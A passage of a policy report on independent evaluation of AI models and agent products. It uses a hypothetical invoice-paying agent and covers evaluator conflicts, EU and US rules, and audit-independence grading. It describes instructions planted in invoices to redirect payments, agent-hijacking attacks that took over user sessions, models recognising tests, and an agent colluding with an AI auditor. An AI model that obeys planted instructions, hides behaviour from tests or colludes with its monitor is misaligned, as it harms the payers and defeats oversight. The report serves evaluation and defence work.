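But access can't make up for a lack of agreed methods. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. That concern applies most to the risk that AI escapes human control. It is much easier to establish whether a model requested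 a payment to the wrong account.

### What would help with agent products

Model developers designed most of these arrangements for risks inside their own companies. Even METR's employee-like access at Anthropic excludes customer data, so METR's team can't use it to find cases where a customer's invoice agent paid the wrong supplier. An evaluation meant for product developers would need different access, some of which only the product developers can provide.

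Records of real work would help most, because they make a test harder for the model to recognise. OpenAI already uses a method it calls deployment simulation, in which a new model responds to real conversations that users had with an older one. One such check used real coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. In 0.25% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 1,200 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

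The software company could let an outside evaluator do something similar with the invoice agent:

1. The company draws a random sample of past runs from its logs, with the wholesaler's permission.
2. A program replaces names, addresses and account numbers. It uses the same replacement each time, so that an account on an invoice still matches the one in the ledger.
3. The evaluator adds planted instructions to some of the invoices and sends the recorded text to the model, one call at a time, as in b3's threat snapshots.
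4. It runs the most successful attacks again in the complete agent, connected to a simulated bank.

The evaluator has to stop each replay once the model departs from the record, because nobody knows what the real ledger or supplier would have returned next. The last step therefore uses a simulation. OpenAI notes that newer models are better at spotting inconsistencies in synthetic data, so a model may recognize the test from a clumsy false address substituted into an invoice. Disguising the records more thoroughly may also make them less like real work.

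Evaluators should also test each model in several widely used harnesses, because the ranking of the models Feng and colleagues tested changed in Codex. OpenAI says it is working to cover more deployment harnesses in its own tests. Outside evaluators don't need special permission from a model developer to test in public harnesses, and the software company can lend them its own harness.

Evaluators need to test a model with the developer's safeguards on and with them off. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 planted invoices fool a model without the developer's filter, and three fool it with the filter on. A company that buys the service with the filter can use 0.3% as a first estimate, but one that rents the same model from a host without that filter should start from 3%. The evaluator should run the test with the filter on from an ordinary customer account, since a developer may have relaxed the safeguards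 on an account it set up for research.

### Security, privacy and delay

Developers have good reason to worry about who holds their secrets, because attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

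The stolen key gave access only to public models, so the theft is a weak reason to refuse tests of models that anyone can already buy. A key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been far more dangerous. That risk is a reason to limit what each key can do and how long it lasts, and to let evaluators do the most sensitive work on the developer's own machines, as METR's team does at Anthropic.

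Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with, because the same facts can matter to competitors and to safety. After four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying AI's effect on research at Anthropic, the company removed the most important evidence from the public report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence could have helped competitors speed up their work, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Readers therefore have to trust the evaluators' account of evidence that the evaluators saw but the public did not. *Total research transparency would be nice* criticizes current norms for making evaluators justify in advance every piece of information they want to share. The maker of the invoice agent can largely avoid this problem, because attack success rates and test conditions reveal little about how a developer trained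 its model.

Privacy deserves more weight in tests of agent products than in most model tests. The invoice agent's logs contain the timber merchant's bank details, and the merchant never agreed to let an evaluator read them. Removing names may not be enough, since an unusual order and its price can identify a small supplier. The evaluator could work on the software company's premises and take away only the results, or use invented invoices, though the model may more easily recognise these as part of a test.

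The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body of the leading developers, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate" to complement developers' internal assessments. Developers would have less reason to fear delay if evaluators split their work in two. Evaluators could run a fixed set of attacks on every new version before release, in a period agreed in advance, and study training and monitoring throughout the year without holding up any particular model. A serious finding from the year-round study could still justify stopping a release.

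## How independent are the evaluators?

Evaluators who spend months inside a model developer rely on it for access and get to know its staff, and either could make them slower to criticise it. The maker of the invoice agent can't judge this risk unless the evaluators disclose their ties to the developer. Its own tests may have a similar problem, because AI models often grade agents, and a grader from the same model family as the agent may miss the same faults that the agent misses.

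### METR's ties to the companies it assesses

METR is the best example because it discloses its conflicts of interest in some detail. It relies on donations, which it can't accept from employees of the leading AI companies. It takes no money from the companies either, but they give it a significant amount of free computing. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that the free computing and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff.

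METR's past evaluations show its dependence on access from developers. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR reports since March 2023, 12 of which were partnerships with the developer. The other three had no company involvement, and all covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can test a GPT or Claude model after its release, but an evaluator needs the developer's consent to test one beforehand.

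These ties affected METR's pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR says its need for good working relationships influenced the design of the process and smaller decisions along the way, though it stands by its conclusions. Any company could leave without the public learning of it. METR objected to redactions only when they seemed important, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

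This is good evidence that relying on companies for access can change what an evaluator's report contains, but not that it changed METR's verdict. The pilot also improved on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit reports to the companies for approval. An evaluator that made the same compromises without disclosing them would look more independent than METR does.

The case that METR's donors compromise its independence is weaker. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a Substack author's claim that METR's funding traces to foundations linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos did not check the claim. Even if it is true,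 a donor's shareholding is a less direct tie than a fee from the company being evaluated.

Evaluators may also hope to work for the companies they assess. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim (2026) compares the movement of outside experts into AI companies with the revolving door between regulators and industry. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of a US professor in comparable fields. Hashim's examples are economists, philosophers and a policy adviser, so they show that such jobs are attractive but not how many evaluators take them.

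A rule against all such ties would leave few people to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. It is more realistic for evaluators to refuse the companies' money. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

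### Accenture inside Anthropic

Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has much stronger commercial ties. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting company would work inside it, testing its models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* says Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

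Accenture also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's products. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group the previous December, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. In March 2026 Accenture launched a security product that runs on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture forecast its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI partners would more than double in a year. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was unsafe for handling invoices, their colleagues could lose business. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict.

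On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter with minimum conditions for embedded evaluators: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, the evaluators should have no other significant business with those companies, and their pay should not depend on what they find. Accenture does not meet the second condition because it has other significant business with AI companies.

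It is less clear whether Accenture passes Anthropic's own test. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it could argue it doesn't depend on Anthropic, even though it has a lot of business to lose.

There are still good reasons to put evaluators inside a company. They can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff directly. One team at OpenAI had seen the message board in May, and an evaluator who regularly spoke to several teams might have told the leaders who handled the July outage about it. Anthropic also points out that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors.

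Accenture's consulting business creates a conflict of interest, but it also teaches the firm how companies connect AI to their ledgers, mailboxes and payment systems, which a specialist in AI risk may not know. This makes Accenture better suited to finding faults than to vouching for safety. If it reports a serious flaw in Claude, readers have good reason to believe it, because the finding goes against Accenture's commercial interest. They have less reason to trust a report that finds no serious flaws.

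### Who controls what evaluators publish

Even an evaluator with no financial ties may have to give the developer control over its report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

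Evaluators' freedom to publish varies widely. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public, according to Reuters. SecureBio, which has Anthropic's lowest tier of access, needs the company's approval to publish.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI allows confidential evidence to be redacted, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which is useful because readers at least learn that something is missing.

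Developers also influence an evaluation by choosing the people involved. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an assessor's team and decides which employees the team meets. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. It would protect trade secrets, but it could make an evaluator more dependent on a single company.

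Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power". SecureBio, for example, had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra before release, although AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, says at least 20 are often necessary.

Employees may also hesitate to speak openly. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, interviews become less useful if staff fear losing their jobs for a frank answer.

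### Grading independence

The accounting profession treats independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading it from 0 to 3 on three separate questions, two of which concern technology.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do the auditor and the audited system share? | Who could alter the evidence without detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own operators | The same model, instructions, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
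| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but not the same version of the model | The operator or the model provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud host | The provider, but only before it signs the record |
| 3 | An outside body, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No AI components, and a separate source of data | Only someone who can break the secure hardware |

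The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. An auditor appointed by a regulator would therefore get 0 if it used the audited company's model to review reports that the company's agent wrote about itself. If a company won't reveal which model and tools it uses, the grade for sharing can't exceed 1.

Accenture would get a 2 for control, since Anthropic pays it. METR doesn't quite fit the scale, because Anthropic doesn't pay it, but no regulator appointed it and its access depends on Anthropic's agreement. A 2 is probably the closest grade for METR too. Giving both a 2 would hide Accenture's much larger commercial interest, so evaluators would still need to disclose their ties in words.

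### When reviewers miss the same faults

A second reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Let p_A and p_B be the chances that two reviewers miss a fault. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss is:

Pr(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

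Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1% of faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.44, both miss 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5%. The second reviewer then catches only about half of the faults the first one misses, instead of 90%.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also use a formula for how many independent reviewers a group of n is worth:

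n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation comes from a study by Guneet Kohli, which found that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. That result implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.44. At the same correlation, 100 judges would be worth 2.2 votes, and adding more judges could never raise the total above 2.3.

The figure of 0.44 is only a rough guide to audits. Kohli's judges scored generated text, and Ghanem and Al-Bander did not recheck how the study arrived at two votes. The number of effective votes also describes how much a panel's average varies by chance, not how often all its members miss the same fault. Taiko Toeda, who replicated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, pointed out that the rate of shared misses depends on why the judges make the same mistakes.

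In one version of the model, no reviewer can catch certain faults. In another, some faults are harder to catch than others, but none is impossible to catch. The two versions give the same results for one or two reviewers, but different results for three or more. The table shows how often all the reviewers miss the same fault.

| Reviewers | Unrelated misses | Some faults fool everyone | Some faults are harder |
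|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | Almost never | 4.64% | 0.94% |

If a line hidden in an invoice works on a whole family of models, adding more judges from that family won't help. More judges will help if the line is merely hard to spot, though less than you would expect from their number. You can't distinguish these cases with only two judges.

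Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that if a reviewer has the same model and tools as the agent, 90% of its misses have a cause it shares with the agent, so it would catch only about 10 of 100 faults that the agent misses. They assume that a reviewer from another vendor would catch about 51, and that several vendors' models combined with a program that follows fixed rules would catch about 86. Only the assumption about a reviewer from another vendor draws on a measurement, which comes from Kohli.

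### Does the weakest grade settle it?

The argument for using the lowest grade is that someone who wants an undeserved good report needs to exploit only one weakness. A dishonest auditor can ignore a fault, an auditor that uses the same model can overlook it, and an operator who can rewrite the logs can delete all evidence of it.

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule on a model of an agent that, much like the invoice agent, matches purchase orders, invoices and receipts. They considered four faults: a planted instruction that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice with a changed payee, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the agent and an AI auditor. They assumed that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches, a hired firm 90% and a regulator's auditor all of them. Because these rates are assumptions, the results follow from the model and don't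 measure how well real audits work.

| Audit | Grades for control, sharing and evidence | Overall | Chance of reporting the fault it handles worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model, signed records | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, nothing shared, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team, nothing shared, records from secure hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
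| Outside firm, different vendor, signed records | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| Outside firm, nothing shared, records from secure hardware | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |

The internal team with the same model reports 5.9% of the faults that leave a trace in the logs. That figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when the researchers vary the two assumptions behind it. The team reports 0% for the worst fault, and this result depends less on those assumptions because an operator who can rewrite the logs leaves no evidence for the team to find.

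Audits with the same overall grade can differ widely. Two audits in the table have a grade of 1, but one has no chance of reporting its worst fault, while the other, by an internal team, has a 51.6% chance. That team also does better than an outside firm with a grade of 2, but this depends on how much the team gains from sharing nothing with the agent. Under a more cautious assumption, its chance falls to 30.6%, and the outside firm does better.

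Averaging the grades would be worse. Across all 64 possible combinations, the average overstated the protection against the worst fault 92% of the time. The lowest grade overstated it 27% of the time and understated it 23% of the time. Multiplying the grades overstated it only 16% of the time but understated it 34% of the time. All three methods ranked the audits about equally well. The model's results are a good reason to reject averaging, but the main advantage of the lowest grade over multiplication is that it's easy to interpret.

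The rule also makes more sense for attacks than for honest mistakes, because a dishonest operator will choose the fault that the audit can't detect. For an honest mistake, such as misreading an amount on an invoice, the average chance of detection may be more useful. The regulator's auditor in the table averages 46.5% across the four faults, even though it scores zero on the worst. A customer should therefore ask for all three grades.

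The model also leaves out false alarms and any faults that human auditors find themselves. A careful accountant who checks the payments by hand could do much better than these figures.

### AI judges for the invoice agent

An AI judge can easily come from the same model family as the agent it evaluates, since most agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. If a software company chose its judge at random from those three families, the judge would match the agent's family a third of the time. In Huyut's simulated bank, agents counted days no more accurately when a second call to the same model checked their work.

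Having people oversee AI judges may not solve the problem. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tested shopping agents with and without AI help. The help raised the average share of successful attacks from 4.0% to 14.2% and led people to try a wider range of attacks. But they often accepted the AI's judgements and draft reports with few changes. AI therefore seems more useful for suggesting attacks than for deciding whether they worked. If the software company wants people to check an AI judge's verdicts, it should have them grade a sample before they see those verdicts.

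An ordinary program can catch many of the invoice agent's faults without an AI judge. For example, it can check account numbers against the ledger, and it can't be persuaded by text on an invoice. The program should get its payment data from the bank, because the agent's logs could be incomplete or altered. An AI judge, preferably from a different model family than the agent's, is still useful for questions such as whether the agent's note misled the bookkeeper.

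The software company can also plant known faults to measure how much its judge's mistakes overlap with the agent's. If the agent misses 100 of 1,000 planted faults and the judge catches 50 of those 100, the judge's true catch rate for such faults is probably between 40% and 60% (95% confidence interval). The company should repeat the measurement whenever it changes either model. If the wholesaler can choose the agent's model, it could unknowingly switch to one from the same family as the judge's, so the test report should name both models.

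## What do laws and public bodies require or provide?

The software company can choose the AI judge for its invoice agent, but it can't make the developer of the model it rents undergo an outside examination. Governments can, and some have begun to. Most of their rules concern catastrophic risks or the developer's own procedures, and none of the rules described below requires an outsider to test an agent that pays invoices.

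The European Union's main law on AI is the AI Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules on models, and developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models.

| Arrangement | What it examines | Who does the work | Access | Who pays | What product developers get |
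|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's duties on developers | The model | The developer | Its own | The developer | A description of the model |
| Code of Practice | The model | The developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Can include the model's internals | Left open, but access after release is free | At most, a published summary |
| AI Office evaluation | The model | The AI Office or its experts | Up to employee level or beyond | The Commission | No right to the results |
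| California and New York | The developer's safety practices | The developer | Its own | The developer | Published documents |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer's compliance and controls | An outside auditor | Set by the law | The developer, which hires the auditor | A published report |
| UK and US testing institutes | Models and some agents | Government staff | By agreement, or public models | Taxpayers | Whatever becomes public |

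### Does EU law require outside evaluators?

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the Code as saying that signatories "must" bring in outside evaluators, with exceptions. By contrast, the *Position Statement* from the think tank interface argues that the EU should make outside assessment compulsory, as it already does for syringes and boilers.

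The AI Act itself does not require outside evaluation. Its strictest rules for models apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to evaluate these models and test them with attacks, but does not mention outside evaluators. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 114* allows "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate.

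The Code goes further. Under its Appendix 3.5, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risk in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for instance one that has already been through the full risk assessment.
- The developer searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

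Signing the Code commits a developer to outside evaluation, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, which need not involve outsiders. EU law therefore doesn't require outside evaluation of every developer.

The first exception could matter to the invoice agent. A developer can use it only if it finds no materially different risk scenario, no material increase in capability on benchmarks and no known change likely to raise systemic risk. A minor update could meet these conditions, though a much more capable flagship model probably wouldn't. The developer could therefore skip outside evaluation of version 3.2 of the rented model even if that version followed more planted instructions than version 3.1, as long as the change didn't affect systemic risk.

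Supporters of compulsory evaluation often point to other industries, and Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* uses the example of clinical trials. But an examiner can test a drug or a boiler against its stated use, and a foundation model doesn't have one. A closer comparison, also cited by interface, is the yearly outside scrutiny that the EU requires for the largest online platforms. Like a model, a platform has many uses, and its business is commercially sensitive.

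### What the Code's evaluators look for

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Developers also have to look for other systemic risks, but a wrongful payment of €1,840 is too small to count as one. An outside evaluator could do everything the Code requires without measuring how often the model follows instructions hidden in an invoice.

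Although the Code applies only to models, it requires evaluators to match the expected conditions of use, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools. Some models' results changed a lot between harnesses, so this is one of the Code's most useful rules for product developers. But it covers only integrations that the model developer plans or knows people use with similar models. A company that rents its model to thousands of businesses may know little about the invoice agent's harness.

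The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, five times what SecureBio had for OpenAI's Astra. That doesn't prove a breach, because the figure is an example and other evaluators may have had longer. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Under this definition, as under Anthropic's similar test, it is debatable whether Accenture counts as independent.

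After release, signatories to the Code have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This gives evaluators a stronger right to publish than SecureBio has in its review for Anthropic, although SecureBio also sees material that the Code's rule on released models doesn't cover.

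### What the software company has a right to know

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a model developer to prepare documents for regulators that include the results of the model's evaluations, which the AI Office can request. The developer must also prepare separate documents that give companies planning to build on its model "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of that model, subject to protection for trade secrets.

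The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the customers' set. They include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, licence, architecture, number of parameters, maximum input size, and information about its training and testing data. They don't include evaluation results, so the maker of the invoice agent can't find out from the minimum contents alone how often the model follows planted instructions.

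The company could argue for more, because the annex is only a minimum. If the developer's own tests show that the model often follows instructions in attachments, that is surely a limitation, and a customer who doesn't know about it lacks a good understanding of the model. The developer could reply that a general warning is enough, or that detailed results would help attackers. Under this wording, the company has a stronger claim to be told about a serious weakness than to see the full test report.

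Since 31 July 2026, the company has been able to take such a dispute to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets product developers report a model developer they believe has broken these rules. The complaint must give reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess it. The Commission handles complaints confidentially but doesn't accept anonymous ones, so a small company that depends on one supplier may hesitate to complain.

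Developers of open-source models don't have to provide either set of documents unless the model has systemic risk. Their customers can at least download the weights and have an evaluator test the model directly.

Information about accidents goes mainly from product developers to model developers and the regulator. Model developers that have signed the Code must help product developers report serious incidents, and must then tell the AI Office about them. The deadline for a first report is normally 15 days for serious harm to property and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Code's commitment on incident reporting doesn't require the model developer to warn its other customers, so the regulator may learn of a dangerous flaw that those customers never hear about.

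### The AI Office's power to test models

From 2 August 2026 the AI Office can evaluate a model without the developer's consent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, it can do so to investigate systemic risks, or when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether a developer complies. It can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can request the model's source code and weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and any access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the tests, so the developer can't study them and prepare for the next round. By comparison, even METR's access at Anthropic excludes the model's architecture.

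When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Accenture's work for Anthropic would count against it, but such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

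These legal powers are strong, but the Commission needs enough staff to use them. In 2025 the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to recruit more like the UK AI Security Institute, which uses head-hunters and offers unusually high pay for government. The Commission also needs one of the two grounds for each evaluation, so product developers can't count on it to test every new model version. The rules on evaluations also give those developers no right to see the results.

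### Who is responsible for a modified model?

If the software company trains its rented model further on old invoices, it may become the model's provider, the party that owes the duties described above. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission's guidelines help companies determine whether they count as providers. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training. For models with systemic risk, the overview also gives a figure of a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

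The software company would come nowhere near this. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. If the model has 100 billion parameters and the company uses 100,000 invoices of 1,000 tokens each, the total is:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is about 55,000 times too little. Changes to the harness don't count because they involve no training. The original developer remains responsible for the model, and the software company is responsible for its product.

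The threshold keeps small companies out of rules meant for a handful of large ones, but computation is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which further training on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. It also cites a study in which most improvements made after training, including scaffolding, raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A company could therefore make a model much more capable, or much easier to misuse, while staying far below the threshold.

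Williams and colleagues consider three remedies: regulate the companies that modify models, make the original developers limit risky modifications, or rely on guidance and existing liability law. Regulating the modifying companies directly could affect many organisations. The number using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modifications, grew from more than 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. Williams and colleagues expect that rules for the original developers will be necessary, along with direct rules for modifying companies that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

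That seems sensible for weapons and cyberattacks, because the model developer can refuse to train a customer's version on dangerous material. It would help less with the invoice agent, because the model developer can't tell whether training on old invoices has made the agent more likely to accept new bank details. The software company has to test for that itself.

The software company could also become responsible for a whole model if it builds the model into a product for the EU market even though a developer outside the EU has explicitly excluded its use there. The company would then count as the model's provider and have to document training that it did not observe.

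### What the US states require

The three state laws are narrower than the EU's rules. They cover only the most advanced models and the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Only a state's attorney general can enforce its law, so neither the software company nor the wholesaler could sue under any of them.

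California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

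From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires developers whose revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and assesses its internal controls for doing so (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Before releasing a new model, developers have to publish safety information, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing its risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

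The audit covers company practice, which the 2026 incidents suggest outsiders should examine. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a developer's framework must address risks from its internal use of models. An auditor could therefore check whether staff follow the framework and whether it covers tests like ExploitGym. But developers write their own frameworks and could make them easier to follow by keeping the commitments vague.

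The audit doesn't have to include new tests of the model, so a developer could pass every year while its model followed 8% of planted instructions. A developer could also release several major models between the law's signing in July 2026 and the start of the audit requirement. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the audit requirement.

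### Pledges and proposals in Washington

The main federal commitment so far is a voluntary accord that the White House released with several of the largest AI companies on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, the companies would monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board would oversee the findings and the company's response.

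The accord doesn't define independence, specify who is qualified or set rules for conflicts of interest. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different assessments. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. A close business partner and a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies might both count as "outside" evaluators.

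Whitford (2026) reported in August that lawmakers had also proposed outside auditors, in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable*. Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

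The critics are right that such a court test would make it hard to act on early evidence, since evaluators usually report failure rates and weak safeguards, which don't prove that a catastrophe is imminent. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. If the final version covered the Illinois law, it could remove the only state audit requirement before the first audit.

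Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that it is hard to predict how people will use an AI system in different settings. This is a problem for proposals that focus on models, but less so for a buyer, which knows what it wants the system for. In product testing, an assessment by the buyer is called a second-party assessment. Congress has required one large buyer, the Defense Department, to assess its major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025).

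### What government institutes have tested

Government institutes can test finished agents as well as models. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, tested ChatGPT Agent by agreement with OpenAI and found two new security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a planted instruction could take over the computer session the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI reported that the attack worked about half the time, and fixed the flaws within one business day.

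A test of the model alone would have missed this attack, because it depended on ordinary software flaws in the product. The UK AI Security Institute also worked with OpenAI that year, mainly on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

The two institutes' work also shows how much a result depends on the attacker's effort. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes new attacks they developed against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The model is now old, but a low success rate for a public set of attacks can still understate an agent's vulnerability to new ones.

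Some of the institutes' results are useful for choosing a model. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. A difference that large is a good reason to avoid a model, even in another harness. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation because anyone can download the model. Its reports on Chinese competitors also serve US policy, so it would help if evaluators in other countries repeated the tests.

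Neither institute's testing is a service for product developers. The UK institute has no regulation to enforce, as the Code's chairs noted in 2025, and both institutes have relied on model developers' consent to test unreleased models. The maker of the invoice agent can use what the institutes publish but can't require them to test its product or the underlying model.

### Which duties reach the finished agent?

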